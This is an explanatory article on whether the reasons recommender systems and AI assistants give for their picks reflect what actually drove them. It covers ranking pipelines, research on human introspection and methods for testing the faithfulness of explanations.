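# Whether the reasons AI systems give for a recommendation match what drove it

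## How recommendations and their reasons are produced

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a person from a large set, such as films on a streaming service, products in a shop, posts in a feed, or applicants for a job. It bases its choices on the person's past behavior, the features of the items, or both. An assistant is a conversational system that runs on a language model, such as ChatGPT. It also recommends items, but in ordinary sentences, as when someone asks it which laptop to buy.

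Both kinds of system often give a reason with the recommendation. Researchers call these reasons explanations, whether they are short labels ("Because you watched...") or whole paragraphs. A reason can sound right and still omit what determined the choice, such as the price, the item's position in a list or an instruction from a sponsor. A driver is any factor that would change the recommendation if it were different. To judge a reason, one has to know where the drivers enter the system and where the words come from, which are often different places.

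### From the catalogue to the screen

No system can score every item in detail for every visitor, so recommendation systems work in stages. Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, part of a course for developers, describes a common arrangement. A fast, rough program first draws up a shortlist; on YouTube, it cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more precise model then scores the shortlist and keeps about ten. Finally, re-ranking removes items the user has disliked, moves newer ones up and makes the selection more varied.

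The social network X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed, so one can follow a single post through a real system. When a user opens the feed, the software fetches the user's recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts the user follows. Candidates come from two main stores: recent posts by followed accounts, and posts by everybody else that a similarity search matches to the user's history. Filters throw out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from a blocked account. A model adapted from Grok-1, the language model of the company xAI, then estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. Liking, replying and reposting are among them, and so are muting the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

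score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

The weights given to predicted actions also drive recommendations. In an invented example, a like counts 1, a repost 2 and a report −20. A post with a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 0.1% of a report scores 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.12. Halving the penalty for reports raises the score to 0.13, which might move the post above another one even though nothing about the post or the user has changed.

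The software then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, and selects the highest-scoring posts. A separate module inserts ads, which appear because someone paid for them.

If the service shows a reason, it usually adds it after these steps. A complete answer to "why this post?" would cover the store the post came from, the filters that removed competing posts, fifteen probabilities, the weights, and the author's other posts. A one-line reason has to omit nearly all of this, including some unflattering details. For example, a shop that ranks products by clicks is unlikely to say so next to them. Google's *Scoring*, from the same course, warns developers to choose carefully what they score for, because a poor choice can promote clickbait or overlong content.

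Publishing a recommendation system's code does not always reveal what drives its selections. Gregor Wiedemann, commenting in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, points out that earlier releases directly revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts, while in the newer version a trained model controls the selection. X presents this change as an achievement, saying its engineers have removed every hand-written feature. Reading the code is no longer enough to find such a preference, so finding one requires running experiments on the system.

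### How a system judges that an item suits someone

The two classical methods are content-based filtering, which compares items with each other, and collaborative filtering, which compares people's histories. In an example of content-based filtering from Google's *Candidate generation overview*, a user watches two cute cat videos and the system recommends more videos of cute animals. Collaborative filtering does not require information about what a video is about. If user A resembles user B, and B likes a certain video, the system recommends it to A, even if A has never watched anything like it.

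Both methods often represent each user and each item as a vector, a list of numbers, and search for items whose vectors are close to the user's. One common measure of closeness is the dot product, which multiplies the lengths of the two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. The angle reflects how well the item matches the user. The length of an item's vector tends to grow with the item's popularity, because popular items appear more often in the training data. If a user's vector has length 1, a niche film with length 1 and cosine 0.9 scores 0.9, while a hit with length 2 and cosine 0.6 scores 1.2. The hit ranks higher even though it matches the user's taste less well, and a reason such as "this fits your taste" would leave out the popularity that put it first.

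The individual numbers in a recommender system's vectors rarely correspond to anything a person could name. *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, by Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, describes the vectors in matrix factorization, a standard form of collaborative filtering, as weights on factors that nobody has interpreted. This is a large part of why it is hard to give accurate reasons for such systems' recommendations.

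*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, describes two ways to use a language model for recommendation. The model can help a conventional ranker, for instance by processing item descriptions, or it can make the choice itself. When the model chooses, the user's wishes and the options often go into the prompt as plain text, and the model writes its pick. A shopper might paste in five laptops, mention that they travel a lot, and get one of the five back.

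A language model's recommendations can depend on factors that mostly don't affect a conventional ranker. Wang and colleagues' survey reports that the order of the options influences which one the model picks, and one study found that it favours those near the start of the list. Other studies in the survey found a preference for AI-generated content. A model that writes freely can also recommend a product that doesn't exist, which a ranker working from a fixed catalogue cannot do.

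### Where the words come from

Sometimes the reason given is a record of what the system used to make the recommendation. Old expert systems logged which of their rules had fired and printed them. Some modern recommenders do something similar by following a path through a knowledge graph, a web of facts linking films to genres, actors and viewers. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample path: the user watched *Interstellar*, *Interstellar* is a drama, *Dark Water* is a drama, so the system recommends *Dark Water*. Because the system reached the film by this path, a sentence that retells it stays close to the real choice, though it doesn't explain why the system took this path rather than another. *From latent factors to language* (2025) applies the same idea to matrix factorization, using a version designed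 to be interpretable and a language model to put it into words.

In other systems, a separate text generator writes the reason without using the ranking, which Jannach and colleagues call the black-box approach. For example, a shop can mine its sales for rules of the form "customers who bought this also bought that" and attach a fitting rule to an item it picked by a different method. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) mentions a more careful variant that trains a second model on the recommender's inputs and outputs, so the text is at least partly based on the recommender's behaviour. Language models have made the careless variant very easy, because they can be given a film's title and perhaps a viewing history and asked why the film suits the viewer. In *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models*, Said (2024) calls the results justifications, since they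 give reasons an item might make sense for the user and don't analyse the algorithm. Of 232 papers Said found from the two years after ChatGPT's launch, only six used a language model to explain recommendations.

Wardatzky and colleagues took 989 film recommendations from their graph-based system and had a language model explain each one using 18 prompts. Some prompts included the graph path behind the recommendation, some included the user's viewing history, and some included neither. When the prompt contained nothing about the user's preferences, the model made them up, describing films the user had supposedly seen or genres the user supposedly loved. Two other models did the same.

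The team then showed a selection of the texts to 216 people, who rated each from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including whether it made the system more transparent. The highest mean rating, 3.63, went to texts written when the model was told only the film, that the reader was a casual viewer, and that the explanation should increase transparency. Texts that drew on the real viewing history scored between 3.49 and 3.57. Texts made from the real path alone scored lowest, at 3.12.

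These results show that a high rating for transparency is no evidence that a text has anything to do with the system. They don't establish that people prefer fabrication, because the path texts were only about one sentence long, and longer texts got higher ratings across the study. The raters were also judging recommendations meant for somebody else, so they couldn't check an invented history against their own memory.

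With an AI assistant, the same language model may both make a recommendation and write the reason for it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such self-explanations, argues that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process ran. On this view, the sentence "I chose this laptop because it is light" is just more likely text, not based on a record of how the choice was made. Still, the computation that made the choice took place in the same model, so traces of it could shape the explanation. Whether they do is an empirical question. A post-hoc reason, which a system composes after the choice is fixed, may or may not be right about the cause.

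### True of the film, false about the choice

A reason for a recommendation can be faithful, factual, plausible or persuasive, and these are separate properties. It is faithful if it names the main drivers of the recommendation and gives no credit to things that had no effect. It is factual if its statements about the item and the user are true, whether or not those facts affected the recommendation. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and persuasive if it makes the reader more likely to take the item. A reason can be plausible without being persuasive. For example, a traveller can believe the line "this hotel paid to be listed first" and book elsewhere because of it.

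Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, give an example of an explanation that is factual but not faithful. A collaborative filter recommends *The Bourne Identity* because people who liked the same films as the user also liked this one. The on-screen text gives a different reason, that it is an action film with a spy hero, like the James Bond and *Mission: Impossible* films the user enjoys. This description of the film is true, but the filter did not use the plot. A faithful explanation would say that viewers who liked those spy films also liked this one.

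The spy plot is probably why all those other viewers liked *The Bourne Identity*, but the system received only their ratings. The film's place in the recommendations would change if the ratings changed, but not if someone rewrote the plot summary in the catalogue. A user who believes the spy story will therefore expect to get rid of such films by telling the service "no more spies", but a pure collaborative filter cannot act on that request.

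An explanation can also make the reverse error and give the right driver but describe the film wrongly, as "Fans of James Bond liked this romantic comedy" would. Maes and colleagues give their own example of a factual error, from a system that does rank by content. It recommends *The Bourne Identity* to a fan of *Casino Royale* because the film is "also in Paris". They call an explanation misleading when it is inaccurate in either way and also persuasive. By their standard, a faithful reason may omit what isn't essential. They also suggest that a service might deliberately misdescribe its method because a content-based explanation can make the system look more advanced, or more respectful of privacy, than "we compared you with other customers" would.

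### What the reasons are for

Unfaithful reasons are not always a malfunction, because services give reasons for several purposes and only some of these call for the truth about the ranking. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven:

- transparency: show how the system arrives at its picks
- scrutability: give people a way to correct the system's mistakes
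- trust: make people more confident in the system
- effectiveness: help people choose things they will be happy with
- persuasiveness: get people to try the item or pay for it
- efficiency: shorten the time a decision takes
- satisfaction: make the system easier or more pleasant to use

Nunes and Jannach reviewed over 200 papers for *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations* (2020) and found that transparency and effectiveness were the most studied aims of explanations. Only seven of the papers focused on scrutability.

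The aims of an explanation can conflict. Tintarev and Masthoff note that "It is a funny comedy" can help someone decide even when collaborative filtering chose the film. That seems right, and the sentence is honest as long as it only describes the film. If "we recommend this because" is added in front, it becomes a false claim about why the film was chosen.

Persuasion conflicts more directly with good decisions, and researchers can measure by how much. The user rates an item after reading only the explanation, then tries it and rates it again. If someone gives a film 5 stars after reading the explanation and 3 after watching it, the explanation oversold the film by 2 stars. Jannach and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Gedikli and colleagues that used a version of this method, in which participants saw full details and a trailer instead of the whole film. Each of the 105 participants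 saw one of ten kinds of explanation. Clouds of keywords about the film's content left almost no gap between the two ratings, though people took longer to read them. Participants overestimated films most when the explanation only stated how many other users had given the film four stars or more. That number may well be accurate, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular person will like the film.

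*Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, describes persuasion as mainly serving providers, such as sellers and content creators, and notes that it sets aside whether the explanation honestly reflects the model. *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), a study of music recommendations shown with information about other people's tastes, found that such explanations did little to help users predict what they would like. It warned that more persuasive ones could increase activity but reduce trust, so the providers' gain may not last.

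*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* points out that transparency can also reduce trust, since an honest account may reveal behaviour that users dislike. In Tintarev and Masthoff's experiments with films and cameras, tailoring explanations to the user made decisions worse, though it may have made users more satisfied. A company that tests its explanations by asking customers whether they like them could therefore unknowingly favour explanations that are less honest or lead to worse decisions.

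Judging a stated reason involves three questions, each of which needs different evidence. The first is what drove the choice. Answering it requires access to the system, or at least the ability to change its inputs and watch the output, for example by altering other viewers' ratings to see whether *The Bourne Identity* drops off the list. The second is which causes the reason names and whether its facts are right. Answering this requires reading the text closely and checking it against the catalogue and the user's history. The third is how the reason affects the user, which requires a test where some people see the spy sentence, others see a faithful one or none at all, and all of them then decide whether to watch the film.

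## When a reason is post-hoc, and when that makes it wrong

A post-hoc reason can be a good one. A shop that checks its own records an hour after making a recommendation, and reads off what tipped the ranking, gives its reason late and may still get it right. Three questions help to keep timing and truth apart:

- Did the process that made the choice also produce the reason?
- Did the reason exist before the choice was final?
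- Would changing what the reason cites change the choice?

Only the last question bears directly on faithfulness. The other two concern the reason's origins, which can make it more or less suspect without settling whether it is right. Suppose a shop recommends a laptop "because it is light". The sentence could have come about in several ways:

| Origin of the sentence | Same process? | Reason first? | Would a heavier laptop lose its place? |
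|---|---|---|---|
| A separate program reads the ranker's records and finds that weight counted most | No | No | Yes |
| An assistant picks the lightest laptop, then writes why | Yes | No | Yes |
| An assistant praises lightness, then picks whatever is at the top of the list | Yes | Yes | No |
| A text generator sees only the product page | No | No | Perhaps, by coincidence |

### Late and right, early and wrong

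*FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) presents a recommender that uses a separate program to write its reasons after the prediction is made, but still bases them on what drove the prediction. A language model first reads old customer reviews and extracts what each user cares about and what each item offers. The software groups these into categories and turns them into numbers. A conventional classifier uses the numbers to predict whether the user will feel positive, neutral or negative about an item. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, then estimates how far each input pushed the prediction up or down. A language model turns the inputs with the largest effects into a sentence. One example of a good reason in the paper is that a guest will enjoy a hotel for its well-equipped gym because exercise matters to them.

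A language model can correctly explain a choice it took no part in if it has an accurate list of what influenced the choice and sticks to that list. The list may be wrong, or the model may depart from it, but neither error comes from writing the reason after the choice.

Many other systems learned to write explanations by imitating customer reviews. Sani and colleagues give examples, including "the pool is nice" for a hotel. That may be true, but nothing connects it to the rating the system predicted.

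The opposite case is a rationale that comes first and has no effect. An assistant might write a long chain of thought (the reasoning text a language model produces before its answer) about weight and battery life, then recommend a laptop just because it is listed first. The mismatch is obvious if that laptop is heavy, but if it happens to be light, nobody can spot the problem by reading the text. Finding it requires reordering the list or raising the laptop's listed weight and seeing what the assistant does. Some developers train models to write the rationale first, but this doesn't guarantee that the choice depends on it. There is also evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer early, so a rationale that appears before the answer may still be post-hoc because the model had already made its choice.

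A third problem arises when the assistant sees only part of the process. Say a shop stocks 40,000 products, a search program cuts them to twenty laptops, and the assistant picks one weighing 1.1 kg "because it is the lightest". The shop also sells a 0.9 kg laptop, which the search program dropped because few customers had clicked on it. The assistant has correctly explained why it chose this laptop from the twenty, but the customer probably wanted to know why it was the best in the shop, and the explanation is wrong as an answer to that question. Honesty would not have prevented this error, because the lighter laptop was never in the assistant's input.

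Maes and colleagues advise that an explanation of a single recommendation should indicate how far it applies to the system as a whole and not imply more than the service can guarantee. "The lightest of the twenty laptops our search returned" would meet that standard. A tester who edits only the list of twenty can make the same mistake as the customer. To find the effect of clicks, the tester would have to change the click counts in the catalogue and rerun the whole process.

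### Two sufficient reasons, and other hard cases

Changing one feature at a time fails to show what drove a choice that has more support than it needs. Suppose a site ranks hotels by adding up points. One hotel gets 6 for its location and 6 for its free breakfast, and its closest rival has 5 in total. If the hotel lost the points for either feature, it would still win 6 to 5, so separate tests would suggest that neither mattered. If it lost the points for both, it would score 0 and lose. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. The two features together are a driver of the choice, although neither is a driver alone.

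The obvious remedy is to change features in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten features make 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of any size. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a feature's contribution over every order in which one could add the features. Either the breakfast or the location alone lifts the hotel to the top, so whichever is added first gets all the credit, and on average each gets half.

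Giving a hotel's location and breakfast half the credit each for a recommendation is fair, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what to change. A guest who reads "half because of the breakfast" might switch off the breakfast preference and be surprised to get the same hotel. The explanation "Either its location or its breakfast would have been enough" is longer but more useful to that guest.

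Which drivers a simplified reason can safely leave out depends on how close the scores are. Suppose a laptop scores 40 for weight, 30 for battery life and 1 for color, a total of 71. If the runner-up totals 60, the reason can leave out color. But if the runner-up has the same scores for weight and battery life and 0.5 for color, only color separates them. "It is light and has a long battery life" then explains why both laptops beat the rest, but not why this one came first.

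A true reason can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a hotel site ranks hotels by location, reviews and the commission each one pays, and recommends a hotel as "central and well reviewed". Both claims are true, and both features affect its rank, since the hotel would drop if it were remote or poorly reviewed. But it also pays a higher commission than its rivals, and would rank fourth if it didn't. Every test of the stated reason would support it, but a tester would discover the effect of commission only by thinking to vary that too.

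Such a reason is unfaithful even though every word in it is accurate. Leaving out the commission differs in kind as well as degree from leaving out a laptop's color, because a guest who learned about the commission would have grounds to distrust the rest of the list too.

Finally, a reason can be right by luck. A text generator that sees only product pages might write "because it is light" about every thin laptop. This reason is correct when the ranker favors light laptops. If the shop then reprograms the ranker to favor cheap ones, the generator still writes the same sentence, which is now false. One correct reason is therefore weak evidence that a system has any access to what drives its choices. Stronger evidence requires many cases, including some where the obvious reason is wrong. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s with the reasons people give for their own choices.

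### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality and explained why. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

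People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect. In another of the experiments, a power saw ran in the hall while students watched a documentary. The noise made no detectable difference to how they rated the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a cause judge which causes are plausible instead of looking up the real one in memory. For example, a stocking's knit sounds like a more plausible reason to prefer it than its place on the table. On this account, people will often be right because plausible causes are often the real ones, but being right doesn't show that they observed their own thinking.

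They cite a study in which Nisbett and Bellows tried to separate the two. Women read a long file about a job applicant, and the researchers varied five details in it, such as whether she had superb grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant's intelligence, likability, sympathy and flexibility, and said how each detail had affected each judgment. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed the effects from one-line descriptions.

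For intelligence, the readers' accounts had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. The readers' figure was −0.31 for likability, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the outsiders did about as badly on all three. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The exact figures call for some caution because each seems to rest on only five averages, one per detail. But the criterion is good, and it also applies to the lucky text generator.

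The researchers had their own doubts about the experiments. Some participants may have denied a cause to avoid looking silly, and others may have been right that something else mattered more than the detail the researchers had varied.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, raise a stronger objection, which they credit to earlier critics. Suppose shoppers look at the stockings from left to right and prefer each new pair if it seems no worse than the last. If the pairs are identical, this rule always selects the rightmost one. The shopper is comparing quality, and position affects only the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks liken this to choosing the last of four apartments, which was viewed on a Thursday. It would be odd, they say, to claim that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy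 article, similarly argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

This objection seriously weakens the claim that the shoppers had no insight, but it does less to support their answers as explanations. Moving the winning pair to the left would probably have made it lose, so position was a driver, and "better quality" was false because the four pairs were identical. A shopper can correctly report the rule they followed without telling a listener what would have changed the result, which is usually what matters to someone judging a recommender.

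More recent work also suggests that people know more about their choices than Nisbett and Wilson thought. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each with nine attributes, and then say how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The correlation between stated and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, similar earlier comparisons typically found correlations of 0.40 to 0.70.

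Morris and colleagues then applied the outsider test. Observers saw all of another person's choices and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. They did worse than the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which is good evidence of some inside knowledge. But the conditions were favorable. The attributes were plainly visible, all of them were respectable reasons to choose a home, and participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. We can't tell from this whether they would have noticed an effect of position. Participants were also much less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, and only 35% to 47% described their method entirely correctly.

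### Defending a choice one didn't make

In the stocking study, nobody can prove that a particular shopper's answer was wrong, because the position effect only shows up across the group. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, designed an experiment that could prove individual answers wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen picture and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

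Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% when everything they said afterwards is included. In the other cases they generally explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between reasons for swapped faces and those for real choices. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice such a swap. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

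Listeners in the face-swap experiment couldn't tell reasons for real choices from reasons for swapped ones by how they sounded. This doesn't show that reasons for real choices are usually invented. Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility as a "radical reading", but some of their participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile when the picture in their hand was solemn.

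It is less clear how blind the participants were. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated the card trick with 30 people. For some of the swaps, an interviewer first spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the participant relive the choice in detail, asking how they had looked at the faces but never why they had chosen one. Participants detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% without one. The sample was small, and the interviewer knew which pictures were false. Detecting a swap also requires only remembering which face one chose, which is easier than knowing why one chose it.

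*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) questions whether people really fail to notice the swaps. In two computer-based experiments with 64 participants, many kept quiet about swaps because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swap was part of the task. The paper estimates that, on average, participants had noticed about 65% of the swaps they didn't report. They later identified 83% of these unreported swaps when the pictures were color photographs of varied scenes, but only 29% when they were faces, which the original experiment used. Their pupils widened even at swapped faces that they neither reported nor later identified, which might mean that they noticed the swap or only that their eyes reacted to it.

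If the covert-detection account is right, choice blindness is evidence about politeness more than self-knowledge, but the stated reasons are no better. In the experiment with color photographs, ten people never objected to a swap, and eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for the picture in front of them, even though they knew it wasn't the one they had chosen.

### From shoppers to software

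The human experiments give a good reason not to judge an explanation by its confidence or detail. This applies to AI assistants too, probably more strongly. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing about why people like particular laptops, hotels and films. Like the outsiders in the job-applicant study, it can produce a culturally plausible reason for almost any pick without any information about how the pick was made.

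Studies of shoppers don't show that an assistant's explanations arise in the same way as a shopper's. A shopper has one memory covering both the choice and the explanation, whereas a shop's ranker and its text generator may share only a product number. Software, however, can keep an exact log of its inputs and calculations, which no shopper can. Morris and colleagues found that people choosing homes had inside knowledge of their choices, but separate experiments are needed to test whether a language model has anything comparable.

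An AI assistant is also far easier to test than a person. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't erase a shopper's memory of the stockings, rearrange them and have her choose again. A tester can start a new conversation, reverse the list and ask again, repeating this until the effect of position can be separated from random variation in the answers.

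## Testing the explanations of a conventional recommender

A tester who can reach a recommender's data and scores, such as the company's own engineer or an auditor, can measure what drove a choice directly. The basic method is leave-one-out influence. The tester deletes one item from the user's history, has the system score the recommended item again, and takes the difference:

influence of an item = score with the item − score without it

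A positive influence means that the item pushed the recommendation up, and a negative one means that it held the recommendation back.

### Five rated films

In an invented example, a service recommends *The Bourne Identity* to someone who has rated five films, with the explanation "because you liked *Casino Royale* and *Mission: Impossible*". *The Bourne Identity* scores 0.80 and the runner-up, *The Matrix*, scores 0.74. All other films score much lower. The tester deletes one rated film at a time, putting it back before deleting the next.

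| Film deleted | New score of *Bourne* | Influence on *Bourne* | New score of *The Matrix* | Now in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gladiator* | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.63 | *Bourne* |
| *Notting Hill* | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.75 | *The Matrix* |
| *Casino Royale* | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.72 | *Bourne* |
| *Mission: Impossible* | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.74 | *Bourne* |
| *Toy Story* | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.75 | *Bourne* |

The explanation names the films with the third and fourth largest influence but omits the top two. It has some basis, since *Casino Royale* contributed to the recommendation, but it isn't faithful.

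*Gladiator* has the largest influence, but it raised both candidates by almost the same amount, so deleting it doesn't change their order. *Notting Hill* added 0.07 to *The Bourne Identity* and took 0.01 from *The Matrix*, a combined effect larger than the lead of 0.06. So *Gladiator* best explains why the film scores so highly, while *Notting Hill* best explains why it ranks first. Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why This, Not That?* that people often want the comparative explanation. They test such an explanation by removing the items it cites, generating the recommendations again and checking whether the two candidates swap places.

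A tester can check the service's own explanation in the same way, by deleting both of the films it names. If the effects of the two deletions are additive, *The Bourne Identity* still leads by 0.02, so the explanation fails. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a test of this kind and a complication. Recommenders usually don't suggest films the user has already seen, so deleting a film from the history makes it eligible for recommendation. If *Casino Royale* itself then takes first place, the explanation seems to pass, but the only reason may be that the system can now recommend *Casino Royale*. The tester should therefore check which film took first place.

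The films that drive a recommendation can seem unrelated to it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) searched for the smallest set of a user's films whose removal would change the top recommendation. For *The Godfather II*, one such set was *Goodfellas* and *The Godfather*, an unsurprising result. For *The Devil's Advocate*, one was *Speed*, *Eraser* and *It's a Wonderful Life*, and removing them should have changed the recommendation to *My Fair Lady*. A text generator designed to give sensible-sounding reasons is unlikely to produce the second set.

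### Why testers approximate

"Deleting" a film can mean two things, because a rating is often used twice. It is part of the input when the system scores films for this user, and it was part of the data that set the model's parameters during training. Removing it from the input takes a moment, but removing every trace of it requires training the model again. An exact test for one user with 200 rated films would therefore take 200 rounds of training.

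Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

change in parameters ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L

Here n is the number of training examples. ∇L is the gradient of the model's error on the deleted example, which shows how strongly that example was pulling on each parameter. H describes how sharply the total error curves around the current parameters, and so how far they would move without that pull. With the new parameters, the tester can recompute any score.

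Tran and colleagues checked such estimates by retraining two neural recommenders, using data from 452 users of the film site MovieLens. For each user, they removed the films the method had picked out and checked whether the predicted replacement took first place. It did for about 57% of users with one recommender and 82% with the other. With the weaker one, estimated and real influences had a correlation of 0.77, but the typical error was about as large as the normal variation in the real influences. They also tested attention weights, which are numbers inside some neural networks that people often read as a measure of importance. These did worse, and more films had to be removed to change the recommendation.

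The explanation "without these two films you would have got *Apt Pupil*" can therefore come from a serious causal method and still be false. Readers can't tell from the wording. The error shows up only when the recommender is retrained without the two films, which a company can do for a random sample of users even if it can't do it for everyone.

### When deleting the right films changes nothing

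Explanations that point to items in the user's history can also fail. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of finding the most influential items in a history, including its own, SPINRec. One test removed the four items that a method ranked highest and checked whether the recommended item stayed in the user's top five. With matrix factorization on a large MovieLens film dataset, it stayed there 91% of the time even for SPINRec, the best method. On a Yahoo music dataset, the figure was 46%.

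The 91% may reflect overlap among the films in a user's history rather than a bad explanation. In the same experiment, when SPINRec's four films were the user's entire history, the recommended film kept on average 88% of its original score. When only those four were removed, it kept 94%. The four films were nearly enough on their own but also nearly unnecessary, like the hotel that would have won with either its location or its breakfast. Someone who has watched thirty thrillers will still be recommended a thriller after a tester deletes any four of them.

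To tell a redundant history from a bad explanation, the tester can keep deleting films, starting with those the method ranks as most influential. Averaged over all the deletions, the recommended film stayed in the top five 41% of the time with SPINRec, 65% with a rule that picks the most similar films in the history, and 81% with a version of SHAP. The similarity rule, which is roughly how a person would guess, picked films that had some connection to the real drivers, but a good deal less than SPINRec's picks.

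SPINRec outperforms its rivals partly because it generates several candidate explanations and keeps the one that scores highest on a fidelity measure. A history of only four films may also be unlike anything in the recommender's training data, which would make its scores for such a user less reliable.

### What "fidelity" measures

Companies often leave the recommender unchanged and build a separate model to explain it. Researchers report the explainer's fidelity, but they use "fidelity" to mean quite different things.

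Fidelity sometimes means coverage, the share of recommendations that a model can explain. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) use it this way in *Learning Post-Hoc Causal Explanations for Recommendation*. *Knowledge is Power, Understanding is Impact* (2023) does the same for systems that explain a product by tracing a path to it through a knowledge graph, and found that one method's coverage fell to 78% when the list had 100 items. Such gaps are useful to know about, but a shop could reach 100% by printing "popular with our customers" beside every product. High coverage can also be a bad sign. As Xu and colleagues point out, if a system recommends the most popular items to everyone, its recommendations have no cause in any user's history, so an accurate "because you bought" explainer should leave those recommendations unexplained.

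Fidelity can also mean agreement between the recommender and a simpler model that imitates it, called a surrogate. *Why didn't more people see it?* (2026) used an item's popularity, its similarity to other items and a few other features to predict how much exposure three recommenders would give it. The surrogate reached an R² of 0.83 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect prediction. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls this kind of agreement external fidelity, as distinct from internal fidelity, which requires the two models to rank the features in the same order of importance.

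When features are correlated, an explanation can predict a recommender's ranking without identifying what drove it. Suppose a shop ranks products by clicks, and cheap products get the most clicks. A surrogate model that uses only prices will predict the ranking well and give "because it is cheap" as the reason. A tester can expose the mistake by finding a cheap product with few clicks and a low rank, or by halving the price of an unpopular product and seeing that its rank doesn't change.

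LIME, another popular method, explains a single recommendation by altering the user's history many times and fitting a simple surrogate model to the results. In *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2021) found that the behavior of LIME-RS, a version for recommenders, depended strongly on which recommender it was explaining. They concluded that it could not be held accountable for its explanations. A simple check is to run such a method several times on the same recommendation. If it names different films each time, at least some of its answers are wrong or incomplete.

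### Reviews as a substitute for reasons

Amazon and Yelp have huge numbers of customer reviews, each with a user, an item and a rating, but nobody has a comparable collection of correct explanations for rankings. Some developers therefore train explanation systems to imitate reviews. They train a model to predict both the rating a user will give and the review the user will write, and then show the predicted review as the reason for the recommendation.

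A guest's review describes the stay, whereas the ranker chose the hotel beforehand, perhaps from clicks alone. Suppose the explanation is "comfortable beds" and the guest later writes exactly that. If the ranker used only clicks, the hotel could switch to uncomfortable beds and keep its rank until the clicks changed. Similarity to a review can show that a system is good at predicting what a customer will write, but not what caused it to choose the hotel.

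The usual similarity measures don't reliably show whether two texts mean the same thing. BLEU counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by their meaning in context. Sani and colleagues show that "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I" gets a BERTScore of 0.94 against the sensible sentence it scrambles, while a good paraphrase of another sentence gets a BLEU score of zero. Xie, McAuley and Majumder (2022), in *On Faithfulness and Coherence of Language Explanations for Recommendation Systems*, give the example of a review that praises a hotel's "great service" and a generated text that praises its "great cookies". The score is high because only one word differs, even though the two texts give different reasons.

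A reader without access to the system can still notice when an explanation doesn't fit the predicted rating, such as warm praise next to two stars. In *The Problem of Coherence in Natural Language Explanations of Recommendations*, Raczyński, Lango and Stefanowski (2023) checked one leading system's output by hand for such mismatches. They argue that the usual measures don't properly capture them.

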